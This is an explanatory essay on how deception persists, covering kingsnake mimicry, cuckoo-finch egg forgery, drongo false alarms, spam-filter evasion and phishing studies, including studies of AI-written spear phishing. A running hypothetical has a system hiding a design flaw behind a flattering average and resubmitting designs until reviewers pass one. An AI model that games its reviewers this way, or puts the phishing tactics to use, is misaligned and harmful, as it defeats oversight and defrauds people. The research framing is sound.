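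Other predators are easier to fool than birds. In further tests by Taylor and colleagues, praying mantises were as wary of an insect that was half fly and half wasp as they were of a replica of a real wasp, whereas jumping spiders were that wary only once the insect was 75% wasp. A hoverfly whose main predators are mantises can therefore keep a poor disguise indefinitely, but the same disguise may stop working before the winter is over if great tits move in.

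### The kingsnakes that outlived the danger

The rule's clearest prediction is that mimicry should decay where the imitated species has died out, because every ringed snake there is harmless and predators always gain by attacking. Something close to the opposite happened in the Carolina Sandhills, a pine savannah where coral snakes were always rare and nobody has collected one since 1960.

Akcali and Pfennig (2014), in *Rapid evolution of mimicry following local model extinction*, measured the red and black on 27 scarlet kingsnakes collected in the Sandhills between the 1970s and the 2010s, and compared them with five coral snakes from before the species went extinct there. Over those decades the kingsnakes came to look more like coral snakes and varied less. To check whether something other than predators was changing the snakes' colours, they also measured 23 kingsnakes from the Florida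 panhandle, where coral snakes are still abundant, and 82 corn snakes from the Sandhills, which are red and black but do not mimic anything. Neither group showed a significant change.

The samples are small, and the year of capture explained only about 22% of the variation among the Sandhills kingsnakes. Akcali and Pfennig also tested the Sandhills and Florida trends separately, which is weaker evidence that they differ than a direct comparison would be. Even if we doubt that the mimicry improved, the data show no sign that it decayed. The Scientist's *Snake Imitators Persist* says the coral snakes vanished about 15 to 20 snake generations ago.

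Akcali and Pfennig give two reasons. Few generations of predators have passed since 1960, and earlier generations faced very unequal risks: a predator that mistook a kingsnake for a coral snake missed a meal, while one that made the opposite mistake could die. Today's predators inherited their caution from those generations. As the coral snakes grew rare, predators became willing to risk attacking a poor match but still avoided a good one, and field experiments show that they still make this distinction. Predators therefore eat the poorly matched kingsnakes and leave the well-matched ones, which makes the mimicry more accurate. Akcali and Pfennig call this "evolutionary momentum".

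The Sandhills case doesn't contradict the attack rule, which describes the best response of a target that knows the current value of *m*. The predators there respond to a value that is decades out of date, and they can't discover that ringed snakes have become safe if they never bite one. Predators that roam widely may also still meet coral snakes elsewhere.

The mimicry should eventually decay. Akcali and Pfennig expect the speed to depend on the generation times of predators and kingsnakes, how much the kingsnakes vary, how much they interbreed with kingsnakes from elsewhere, and how strongly predators select against the pattern. Hunger among predators could start the decay. In Live Science's *Weird Case of Look-Alike Snakes Surprises Researchers*, Pfennig said that a drought, for instance, might favour bolder predators and break the pattern down rapidly. *The Effect of Alternative Prey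 on the Dynamics of Imperfect Batesian and Müllerian Mimicries* (Lindström, Alatalo and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment with birds that supports him. Imperfect mimics disappeared from the prey population when other food was scarce, but came under less pressure when it was plentiful.

Kingsnakes further north show the later stages. Pfennig and Mullen (2010), in *Mimics without models*, report that scarlet kingsnakes live up to 650 kilometres beyond the range of coral snakes, in areas they probably entered within the past 10,000 years. Predators there attack the ringed pattern more often than a plain one, and the resemblance has been eroding despite continued interbreeding with mimics from the south. So the fixed trick does fail once coral snakes are gone, but it has lasted at least half a century in the Sandhills, and traces of it have lasted far longer in the north.

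### What the transit reviewers can tolerate

A predator that ignores a true warning may die, while one that believes a false warning only loses a meal. For the transit reviewers, believing wrongly is the worse mistake, because accepting a bad design gives the city a bad line, while doubting a good one gives them some extra work.

They can also check before deciding, an option the attack rule leaves out. Some predators do this too. For *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (2022), He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues put out 4,800 mealworms in parks in Nanning and Kyoto. Some were bitter, others were harmless mimics, and the share of mimics differed from park to park. Birds most often tasted a mealworm and left the rest of it when 40 or 60% were mimics, which is when colour was least useful for predicting whether a mealworm was bitter. When nearly all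 the mealworms were one kind, a taste would rarely have changed the bird's decision.

Suppose that checking a design costs the transit office *k* and reveals every flaw, that passing a bad design costs *L*, and that a share *q* of designs is bad. Checking a design then saves *qL* on average, so it is worthwhile when *q* > *k*/*L*. If *k* = 1 and *L* = 100, reviewers should start checking once more than 1% of designs are bad, whereas a predator with *c* = 9*b* should tolerate fakes until they make up 90% of what it meets. Approving everything when one design in ten was bad made sense only for reviewers who could not tell the designs apart. With a working check, each check at that rate costs 1 and saves 10 on average.

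A less reliable check raises the threshold. If it catches only a share *d* of the bad designs, it is worth making when *q* > *k*/(*dL*), so a check that misses half of them is worth making when *q* is above 2%. A check of the wrong feature has a *d* of zero and is never worth making, however small *k* is. For example, reviewers who recalculated the average waiting time would only confirm that the average is correct, like predators that look at a snake's rings but ignore their order.

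In general, a target tolerates many fakes if it would lose a lot by ignoring a true signal, would lose little by believing a false one, and can't easily tell them apart. This is why people still leave a building when the fire alarm rings, even if every alarm they remember was false. A target should tolerate few fakes if it would lose a lot by believing one and can easily check, as when a jeweller buys gold from a stranger. Anyone estimating how long a fixed exploit will last should therefore ask which mistake the target fears more before asking how clever the target is.

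To use the threshold, reviewers need to know how many designs are bad. If every design contains the flattering average, *q* is 100% and checking would be worthwhile immediately. But reviewers who approve everything unchecked find this out only from finished lines, and by then they may have approved all ten designs.

Random audits would expose the flaw sooner. If the office audits one design in five, chosen at random, and an audit always exposes the flaw, the chance that the trick survives *n* designs is 0.8 to the power *n*. Adding up these chances for ten designs gives an average of about 3.6 bad approvals before the first audit. If the office audits half the designs at random, the average falls to about one. Both figures assume that the flaw stays the same across designs, as a kingsnake's rings do.

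## Checking whether tricks can change without understanding: cuckoos and drongos

Unlike the kingsnake, whose rings are fixed for life, some deceivers change their tricks as their targets get better at detecting them. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and over many generations the eggs have come to look like the hosts' own. The fork-tailed drongo, an African songbird, scares other animals away from their food with false alarm calls and can switch to a different call for the next theft. If such changes keep working on targets that learn, and nothing in the deceiver represents what the target knows, then an exploit can fit a target without tracking it, and premise 5 is false.

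### How an egg comes to match

Cuckoos are brood parasites, meaning they leave other species, their hosts, to raise their young. A common cuckoo chick pushes the hosts' own eggs out of the nest, so parents that accept the cuckoo's egg usually lose their whole brood.

The arms race doesn't require either side to have any idea of what the other is doing. It can begin with a parasite egg that looks nothing like the hosts' eggs. Host parents that throw out the odd egg raise more chicks than those that don't, and the chicks inherit the tendency, so rejection spreads. The parasite's eggs vary too, and the ones that hosts mistake for their own are the ones that hatch, so later generations of parasites lay better copies.

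Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke tested this account in the 1980s by putting artificial eggs in the nests of British birds. Reed warblers, a common host, were more likely to reject eggs that looked unlike their own. Dunnocks accepted almost any egg, and the cuckoos that use dunnock nests lay eggs that look nothing like a dunnock's. Species that cuckoos cannot use, such as those that feed their chicks seeds, rarely rejected odd eggs. So hosts seem to have become wary because of cuckoos, and cuckoos seem to have evolved matching eggs only where hosts are wary. Each female cuckoo tends to favour one host species, and *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* reports at least fifteen types of cuckoo egg in Europe.

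Davies and Brooke also put chicks of the wrong species into nests, and none of the four host species they tested, including reed warblers, discriminated against them. A host can therefore be easy to fool with a chick even if it is very hard to fool with an egg, and the parasite only has to change the part of the trick that the host checks.

*How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* explains that once parasites lay good copies of host eggs, hosts have two defences left. They can get better at noticing small differences, or their own eggs can change so that the copies no longer match. Davies and Brooke found no evidence that cuckoos had changed the egg patterns of the hosts they studied, but in parts of Africa, host eggs have changed much more in response to parasites.

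### Signatures and forgeries

The tawny-flanked prinia is a small warbler whose main parasite in southern Zambia is the cuckoo finch. Each female prinia lays one type of egg all her life, but other females lay different types. The background may be white, blue, brick red or olive green, and the markings also vary widely. Biologists call these patterns signatures. *An evolutionary chase* compares them to passwords, because a parasite's egg that matches one female's eggs won't match those of most of her neighbours.

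Cuckoo finches also lay eggs in a range of colours. In *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012) compared eggs from 2007–2009 with a collection from the same area, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, to find out whether the finches' egg colours had changed along with the prinias'. They measured the colours and used what biologists know about birds' eyes to calculate how different any two eggs would look to a bird.

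In less than 40 years, the eggs of both species had become more varied. After a correction for sample size, each species' recent eggs covered nearly four times as much of the range of colours that birds can see as its older eggs had. Olive eggs had become much more common among the prinias, while the cuckoo finches had changed from laying mostly red eggs to mostly blue ones.

If the parasites' eggs were changing to follow the hosts' eggs, they should match host eggs from their own period better than those from another. The old prinia eggs were clearly closer in colour to the old cuckoo finch eggs than to the recent ones. The recent prinia eggs were also closer to the cuckoo finch eggs of their own period, but only slightly, and the difference usually disappeared when Spottiswoode and Stevens repeated the test with smaller, equal samples. Recent parasite and host eggs also matched each other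 less well than the old ones had, so the hosts may have been evolving faster than the parasites.

This evidence is correlational, and there was no population of prinias without parasites for comparison. Spottiswoode and Stevens consider other explanations, such as fading in the collection, and find them unlikely. Fading could hardly turn red eggs blue. They also cite David Lahti's finding that birds' eggs became less varied over a few centuries without brood parasites, as we would expect if parasites maintain the variety.

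The most important detail for premise 5 is how a cuckoo finch chooses a nest. She usually picks the right host species, but among the prinias she lays more or less at random instead of looking for a female whose eggs resemble her own. She succeeds when the eggs happen to match, and prinias throw out many of those that don't. The lineage has kept up with changes in prinia eggs for decades, although no bird in it responds to the eggs in front of her, let alone to what the host knows.

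### What blind guessing can achieve

We can calculate how well such a parasite should do. Suppose a host species has *n* types of egg and rejects every egg that isn't of its own type. Let *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on be the shares of hosts that lay each type, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on the shares of parasites that lay them. If parasites choose nests at random, the chance that an egg matches is

*p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ.

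Suppose there are six egg types, and 40% of hosts lay white eggs with dark speckles while 12% lay each of the other five. A parasite that lays the common type matches 40% of nests, while one that lays any other type matches 12%. The common type therefore spreads among the parasites. Hosts that lay it then lose more broods than other hosts, so it becomes rarer among the hosts. This is frequency dependence again, and it pushes the host types towards equal shares. Once all *n* types are equally common, a parasite matches 1/*n* of nests whichever type it lays, so no change in its eggs can improve its chances.

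In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a host that comes close to this. The zitting cisticola, another Zambian warbler, lays eggs that are blue or white, with small speckles or large blotches, and with pale or dark markings. No bird lays eggs with dark blotches, so there are six types. The researchers replaced one egg in each of 90 nests with an egg from another cisticola. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 eggs that differed in type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 that matched. They threw out one of their own eggs in only one of the 90 nests.

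With six equally common egg types, a parasite that laid its eggs without regard to type would succeed one time in six, or about 17%. Using measurements of real cuckoo finch eggs, Dixit and colleagues estimate that zitting cisticolas accept 15%, compared with 35% for prinias, whose eggs vary continuously. Because a prinia's own eggs aren't sharply distinct from foreign ones, she accepts more parasitic eggs and also rejects more of her own. The study covers only four host species, and something other than the six types could explain why zitting cisticolas do so well. But Dixit and colleagues point out that most alternatives, such as sharper eyesight, should reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

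Cuckoo finches survive even though their trick works only 15% of the time. A female could do much better by looking first and laying only beside eggs like her own. Hosts might then accept about nine in ten of her eggs, judging by the 35 out of 38 accepted in the experiment. She would need to compare eggs, which is much simpler than representing what the host knows. So even where blind variation keeps a deception going, a little information about the individual target can multiply its success rate.

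### What selection cannot reach

Selection can spread a better egg forgery only if some parasite lays it. Spottiswoode, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host–parasite coevolutionary arms race*, found a reason cuckoo finches may never lay some of the eggs they need. The team collected DNA from 196 cuckoo finches in 141 nests and compared the birds' maternal lines with the eggs they hatched from. Each kind of forgery came from its own maternal line or lines. A daughter therefore inherits her egg colour from her mother, almost certainly through the W chromosome, which only female birds carry.

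Cuckoo finches raised by different hosts mate freely with one another. If egg colour also came from the father, a female whose father grew up in a cisticola nest might lay cisticola-like eggs among prinias. Because she inherits the colour from her mother alone, her eggs still mimic those of the prinias.

But inheriting egg colour only from the mother also prevents two family lines from combining their colours. One line that targets prinias lays blue or white eggs, and the other lays red or white ones. An olive-green egg needs both the blue and the red pigment. Chickens inherit egg colour from both parents, and when the geneticist Reginald Punnett crossed blue-egg and red-egg breeds, he got birds that laid olive-green eggs. Cuckoo finches probably can't combine the pigments this way, and nobody has found one that lays olive-green eggs, even though the colour has become more common among prinias.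 The prinias seem to inherit their egg colours from both parents. Among 121 females, Spottiswoode and colleagues found no link between maternal line and egg type.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since nobody has identified the genes that colour cuckoo finch eggs. Inheritance is less restrictive in the common cuckoo. AlphaGalileo's *Cuckoos* reports that European cuckoos inherit the base colour of their eggs almost entirely from their mothers, but that the pattern depends more on genes from both parents. They might therefore evolve new patterns faster than new colours.

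Spottiswoode suggests in *Scientists crack egg forging evolutionary puzzle* (Almeroth-Williams, 2022) that prinias may eventually produce egg signatures that cuckoo finches cannot forge. The parasites might then have to switch to host species that have never encountered them, or rely on young female prinias that haven't yet learned what their own eggs look like.

Cuckoo finches have so far kept up with their prinia hosts on at least one feature of their eggs, the complexity of the markings. Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, measured this complexity on 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. The measure combines features such as the number of markings and how much they vary in size and position. Prinia eggs have more complex markings, and prinias are more likely to reject an egg that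 differs from their own in complexity. More complex markings should therefore help cuckoo finches match prinia eggs and help prinias lay eggs that differ more from the parasite's.

Both species changed in that direction. Eggs from 2012–2020 were about 16% more complex than those from 1970–2002, and the researchers detected no difference in how fast the two species changed. They also detected no improvement in the match, which they estimated had improved by 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% loss to a 12% gain. A computer program that used only complexity to tell the two species apart was right for 72% of the old eggs and 70% of the recent ones. The researchers could have missed a small improvement, but the cuckoos' eggs clearly still differ in complexity from the drongos' eggs.

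By this measure, the deception is about as good after half a century of change as it was before. A cuckoo finch egg that never changed would presumably deceive hosts less well by now, so the case supports premise 4. It counts against premise 5, because the eggs changed without the parasites tracking anything.

### The drongo's next call

A drongo can change its call after a failed theft, whereas a cuckoo finch can't change her eggs when a prinia throws one out. Tom Flower, Matthew Gribble and Amanda Ridley reported in 2014 on 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. The birds spend more than a quarter of their time following other animals, such as meerkats and pied babblers (ground-feeding birds). When a drongo sees a predator, it gives an alarm call, and the animals run for cover. But it sometimes gives the same kind of call when there is no predator and an animal it is following has just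 found a large piece of food. The animal flees, and the drongo takes the food it dropped. Drongos get 23% of their food, by weight, from such thefts.

Each drongo has 9 to 32 alarm calls, and the average is 17. Across the population, Flower and colleagues counted 51 types in false alarms. Six were the drongo's own, and the other 45 copied the alarms of other species. They recorded 688 attempts to steal food in 847.5 hours of observation. Drongos that could copy a target's own alarm used it more often against that target than against others.

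To test whether copying helped, the researchers gave food to 20 babblers and played them recordings. Each babbler heard four drongo calls, 20 minutes apart: a territorial call, the drongo's own alarm, a copied starling alarm, and a copied babbler alarm. Babblers took longer to start feeding again after either copied alarm than after the drongo's own alarm. The copied babbler alarm worked no better than the copied starling alarm, so the experiment doesn't explain why drongos match the call to the target. Flower and colleagues suggest that matching may be a reliable rule of thumb when the value of each call keeps changing.

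In another experiment, 22 babblers heard sets of three alarms. When all three were the same, the birds resumed feeding sooner after the third than after the first. When the third was different, they stayed away from their food about as long as they had after the first. This happened whether the change was from the drongo's own alarm to the copied starling alarm or the other way round. The babblers had become used to a particular sound, but this did not make them doubt a different one.

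Wild drongos take advantage of this. When they tried to rob the same target again, they changed their call in 74% of 151 attempts. That figure alone is weak evidence of skill, because a bird choosing at random among 17 equally likely calls would change 16 times out of 17 (94%). Drongos were more likely to change calls after a failed theft than after a successful one, which is stronger evidence. After a failure, they were also more likely to get the food if they changed the call than if they repeated it. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, and the second rests on 60 attempts. The playbacks make the second more believable, since they show that changing the call is enough to renew the babblers' fear.

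The simple rule of trying another call after a failure would produce most of this behaviour. The drongo would need to remember only its last call and whether it got the food, which puts it in the grade of deceivers that change their exploit according to the target's last response. If it also remembers which calls a particular target has stopped believing, it is keeping a record. Some researchers treat such flexible use of true and false signals as evidence of something like theory of mind. Flower and colleagues reply that similar behaviour in different species may come from different mechanisms. They compare the drongo's changing calls with the changing surface proteins of the parasites that cause malaria and sleeping sickness. These changes let the parasites escape the immune system, and nobody thinks the parasites have beliefs about their host.

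Flower and colleagues also doubt that the trick can work forever, because targets may eventually get used to every call a drongo has. How soon that happens depends on how quickly targets forget. Suppose a drongo has 17 calls and each fools a target twice before the target ignores it. If targets never forget, the drongo gets 34 thefts before all its calls stop working. If an ignored call becomes convincing again while the drongo works through the other 16, which takes 32 thefts, the drongo can keep rotating its calls indefinitely. At the observed average of about 0.8 attempts an hour, 32 attempts take roughly 40 hours of following, spread over several days.

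The more serious limit is that a target that can recognise individual drongos could judge the caller instead of the call. False alarms in any of the 17 calls would then reduce the target's trust in that drongo, so learning a new call would not help. The drongo would have to hide its identity or give enough true alarms to remain credible.

### What to look for in a deceiver and its target

The cuckoo finch and the drongo have little in common, but their deception depends on the same three conditions. Something must produce new versions of the trick, success or failure must affect which version comes next, and the target must not carry over what it learned from the last version. Anyone who wants to rule out lasting deception by a system that doesn't track beliefs should check for these conditions.

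The source of variation limits what a deceiver can try. For the transit system, a judge would ask how many versions the engineers produce and how much the designs differ. If every version must report the same measurements, the engineers have fewer ways to hide a flaw, just as a parasite that cannot mix its pigments cannot mimic an olive-green egg.

The signal of success can be very crude. The only feedback a cuckoo finch lineage gets from a prinia is whether an egg survives, so an office that rejects designs without explaining why is still giving a signal. Suppose one design in ten is good, good designs always pass, and each bad design has a 5% chance of fooling the reviewers. If the system submits a single design, the chance that the city ends up with a bad one is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. If the engineers keep submitting new designs until one passes, the chance rises to 0.045/(0.1 + 0.045),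 or about 31%, even though the reviewers are just as careful and the system has learned nothing about them.

Whether the target generalises is usually the hardest condition to judge. If the transit reviewers learned only to ask for the waiting time at each stop, a later design can show short waits everywhere and hide that passengers miss their connections. They would generalise if they concluded that the designer's choice of summary can mislead, and began to calculate their own figures from simulated journeys. They could also stop trusting the system altogether, but then they would lose any useful information it provides. A similar loss may explain why babblers go on listening to drongos. A babbler that ignored every drongo call would keep more of its food but miss the warnings about real predators.

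## Checking whether wary targets can be avoided: spam and phishing

When a host throws out a cuckoo finch's egg, the finch can lay her next one in another nest, so her lineage survives even if the trick usually fails. People who send deceptive email in bulk have a similar advantage, because they can ignore everyone who sees through the trick if enough recipients are new to it. Spam is unwanted bulk email. A phishing message poses as a trusted sender, such as a bank or employer, to get people to click a link or hand over a password.

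These senders face two kinds of target that learn. Filters are programs that block suspicious messages, and users read whatever gets through.

### How a filter scores a message

Developers train a simple spam filter on messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. The filter estimates how much more common each word is in one group than in the other. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and "prize" appears in 10% of spam but only 1% of legitimate mail. The odds that a message with this word is spam are then 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 8% of legitimate mail, the odds for a message with both words fall to 10 to 8, or about 56%. A filter that blocks everything above 90% would stop the message with only "prize" and let through the one with both words.

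This filter treats each word as separate evidence and multiplies the ratios. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each word has a fixed weight, and the filter blocks a message if the sum of its words' weights exceeds a threshold. Researchers call this a linear filter. It learns when developers retrain it after users report spam that got through.

Training a filter on past messages assumes that future ones will resemble them. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that a filter can get worse quickly once senders learn to defeat it, leaving developers to keep rebuilding it by hand. They treated the contest as a game in which the sender looks for the easiest change that gets a message past the filter, and the filter takes that change into account when it judges the message. In tests on spam, this filter did much better than one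 trained in the usual way.

Their sender knew exactly how the filter worked, an assumption Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). They asked how a sender could learn enough about a filter to evade it, found efficient methods for linear filters, and demonstrated them on real spam data. Both sides can keep adjusting after that. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton asked in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* whether the contest reaches an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

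### What the sender has to know

The senders in these games have to know how the filter behaves, but they don't need to know what any reader believes. This seems to count against premise 5, the claim that fitting an exploit to a target requires tracking what the target knows, if only readers are counted as targets. The filter is also a target, and a sender who has worked out its weights has a representation of what it has learned about spam. The sender can use this to predict how the filter will classify a message that nobody has sent before, which is close to belief tracking for such a simple target. A sender who just keeps changing a message until one version gets through needs much less, and resembles a drongo that tries another call after a failed theft.

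A filter's weights also contain information about people, because users decided which messages counted as spam. The filter is therefore a model of people in the broad sense, and a system that starts without any such model could acquire a rough one by learning to get past it. The same could happen in the transit office if the office screened designs with a program trained on its reviewers' past decisions.

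### Why an implausible story can pay

A message that gets past the filter still has to fool a reader, yet some fraudsters tell stories that most readers find ridiculous. In one well-known scam, a stranger offers a share of a secret fortune and later asks for money to release it. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) reports that 51% of the scam emails in one online catalogue mention Nigeria and a further 34% mention another West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with this scam, so mentioning it seems a poor choice for someone who wants as many replies as possible.

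Herley's answer is that the sender doesn't want as many replies as possible. The first email costs almost nothing, but the sender then has to spend time on everyone who answers, and most of them will back out before they pay. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. By the same reasoning as in the predator's attack rule, pursuing everyone is profitable when

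*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*).

If only 1% of people would pay, *G* has to be more than 99 times *C*.

An implausible story can help a scammer. Suppose each victim brings a net gain of $1,000. A plausible story attracts many replies, while an implausible one puts off some of the victims and nearly all of the sceptics.

| Story | Replies | Victims | Profit if each failed pursuit costs $20 | Profit if it costs $1 |
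| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | −$9,800 | $9,010 |
| Implausible | 60 | 6 | $4,920 | $5,946 |

With these invented numbers, the implausible story is the better choice whenever a failed pursuit costs more than about $4.27. Sceptics delete the email, so the sender spends no time on them and never has to find out what any of them suspected. The implausible story loses this advantage if pursuit becomes cheap, as it might if an AI system conducted the conversations.

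Without this self-selection, wary people are much harder to avoid. Herley considers an attacker who, given one person who would pay and one who would not, can tell which is which 90% of the time, and who gains nine times as much from each success as he loses from each failure. If 10% of people would pay, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of them. If only 1% would, it reaches 34% of that smaller group, because pursuing the rest would waste too much effort on people who never pay. A tenfold drop in the number of people who would pay therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24. The attacker could do better by learning to recognise likely victims, but that takes many examples of victims, who are rare.

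Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests that novices may be sending most of the Nigerian emails because the format is familiar and cheap, while a few better stories make more money. This is a fair objection, and Herley's argument is stronger evidence that screening out wary targets can be profitable than that fraudsters do it deliberately. But on either account, senders keep using a fixed story without tracking what anyone suspects.

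### How long a phishing campaign lasts

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, timed phishing attacks using web traffic from October 2018 to September 2019 at a large financial company that phishers often impersonated. The traffic showed when the company's customers visited many of the fake pages. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Security organisations detected it after about nine hours, by which time 63% of the victims had visited, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect.

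The 21 hours reflect how long a phishing address lasts, not how long people need to learn the trick. Browser warnings protect everyone who uses the browser, including people who would have noticed nothing wrong, but they apply to a particular web address. The phisher can put the same page at a new address and send the link to other people, so the same story may go on working for years.

Attacks also varied widely around the average, with the biggest 10% accounting for 89% of the victims. When Oest and colleagues grouped the pages by domain, the average campaign lasted 13.55 days, and the one with the most victims lasted 259 days. The large campaigns whose pages they examined used various techniques to hide from automated security checks. Their operators had adapted to the security systems and could ignore what readers believed.

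### What users learn

Many employers try to make their staff warier by sending them simulated phishing emails and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial of this method among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The employees received one simulated email a month for eight months in 2023. Four training groups saw different kinds of lesson if they clicked, while a control group saw only an error page.

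The training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made far more difference. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for the least successful email, while 30.8% fell for the most successful. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently employees had taken their compulsory annual security course and how often they clicked.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who left one unfinished, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees, by Lain and colleagues, in which people who received training clicked more often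 than those who didn't.

By the end of the eight months, 56% of the employees had clicked at least once. If the same gullible people had clicked every time, the total would have stopped at about 31%, the rate for the most successful email. If clicks had been random, at the average rate of about 13% (weighted by the number of recipients of each email), the total would have reached about two-thirds. The actual total is closer to the second figure, so many people who are careful one month are caught in another. A sender can therefore reach unguarded people without knowing who they are, by writing to everyone again.

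The trial is a weaker test of what people learn from a real loss. The employees lost nothing by clicking, and those who saw only an error page may never have realised that anything had happened. Someone who has lost their savings would presumably be more careful afterwards.

People may learn to recognise a familiar type of phishing email. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing emails to staff at a German university. A generic email modelled on earlier training exercises fooled 4.1% of recipients, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% in two campaigns in 2024. However, Czybik and colleagues note that holidays and unused accounts could also have lowered the rate.

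### Whether tailoring beats volume

The German experiment, which involved 7,741 people, was designed mainly to test emails that AI models had tailored to each recipient using public information. On average, 10.0% of recipients clicked on these, compared with about 3.9% for generic emails. An expert also wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, and 24 of the 99 that arrived led to a click. The AI-written emails cost about three cents each, while the expert spent up to seven minutes on each email they wrote.

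The benefit of tailoring is probably smaller than these averages suggest. Only people with some public information online received tailored emails, while most generic emails went to people with none. Among people with a small or moderate amount of public information, about 12% clicked on a tailored email and 7 to 8% on a generic one written by AI. Among those with the most, the rates were 6.3% and 5.6%. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI models tended to drift away from the specific facts about a person when given more material.

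Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, found a much larger difference among 101 volunteers, most of them probably connected to universities. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for tailored emails produced entirely by AI, and 56% when people could correct the AI's work. Each group had only about 25 people, so one person's click changed the rate by about four percentage points. The ordinary emails may have been worse written as well as less personal. The volunteers may have clicked so much more than the university's staff because they expected targeted marketing emails, whereas the university had warned its staff about phishing.

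Personal details can also backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their work. The odds that someone said they would click rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest, but participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague. Participants knew every email was fake, so their answers are a better guide to what makes a message convincing than to how often people would click at work.

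Sending more generic emails is a good substitute for tailoring only while there are more people to write to. At the German averages, a tailored email gets about 2.6 times as many clicks as a generic one, so a sender of generic emails could get as many clicks by writing to about 2.6 times as many people. If the list is fixed at 1,000 people, tailoring would raise the number of clicks from 39 to 100 for about $30.

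Tailored phishing still needs a large supply of targets to cover its setup cost. In an economic model by Heiding and colleagues, an AI phishing system breaks even only after reaching about 2,800 to 46,000 people, depending on how often a click leads to a payment. The model doesn't account for people becoming more careful as such emails become common.

These AI-written emails used facts such as a person's job or research interests, but not what the person knew or suspected about phishing, so a sender can gain from personal information without tracking the recipient's beliefs. But we can't infer from these emails how well a system without any model of people would do, because the language models that wrote them had presumably learned a great deal about how people respond to messages.

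Filters may have more trouble with such emails than with copies of the same text. The German university's commercial security system flagged only one of 3,949 test emails. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, how suspicious each email was, it flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. That test included too few legitimate emails to show that false alarms are rare, because a filter that wrongly blocked 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 18.

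### When there are no new targets

A deceiver can keep using the same trick without tracking what any target knows, as long as enough new or unguarded people who haven't learned about it keep arriving. This holds even if everyone the trick has fooled becomes immune. It is another exception to premise 4, the claim that lasting success requires changing the exploit.

The transit office has no such supply. Suppose five reviewers decide by majority vote, and the flattering average fools each of them once. After the first bad line, all five know what to look for. If one reviewer leaves each year and nobody briefs the replacements, newcomers will be the majority by the fourth year, and the average could work again. But the designs would have to leave it out until then, because newcomers would learn what was wrong with it each time it was rejected. A note in the office's checklist would protect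 later reviewers too.

Occasional carelessness is also less of a risk for the office. Suppose each reviewer has a 13% chance of missing a flaw, similar to the average click rate at UC San Diego Health. A phisher who needs only one of five people to slip would succeed about half the time, while a bad design that needs three of five votes would pass less than 2% of the time if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. But if all five rely on the same summary, one misleading average could fool them all, and requiring three votes would give the city no extra protection.

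## Checking whether general signs of trustworthiness are enough

If all five transit reviewers rely on the same summary, a deceiver needs to know about the summary but nothing about the reviewers. Much the same may be true of people in general, because most of us trust some faces more than others and think an argument is strong if it is full of facts. A deceiver that imitates these cues could get past almost anyone's vigilance without tracking what any particular target knows.

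### Why people use cues that can be faked

Cues like these are quick to check and usually reliable. A reviewer can see in a minute whether a design comes with clear maps and a careful explanation, while checking its forecasts might take weeks. Relying on the cues is reasonable if careful designers usually write careful documents.

Suppose 90 designs in 100 are good, and that 80% of the good ones but only 20% of the bad ones have careful documents. Then 72 good designs and 2 bad ones have them, so under 3% of the well-documented designs are bad, compared with 31% of the rest. Now suppose that software makes careful documents easy to produce, and 80% of the bad designs have them too. Then 10% of designs are bad whether or not they have careful documents, so the cue no longer helps distinguish good designs from bad ones.

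The weight of a cue depends on how much more common it is in one group than in the other, as with the words in a spam filter. Here that ratio falls from 4 to 1. The reviewers may not notice, because nine in ten well-documented designs still turn out well.

### Synthetic faces

People judge how trustworthy a face looks within a tenth of a second, which makes a profile picture an easy way to gain trust. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested how people respond to computer-generated faces. Scientific American reports that one group told real faces from synthetic ones with 48.2% accuracy, and that a second group, which got feedback on its choices, reached only about 59%. Another group rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy on average than the real ones (4.82 compared with 4.48), the opposite of what Nightingale and Farid had expected.

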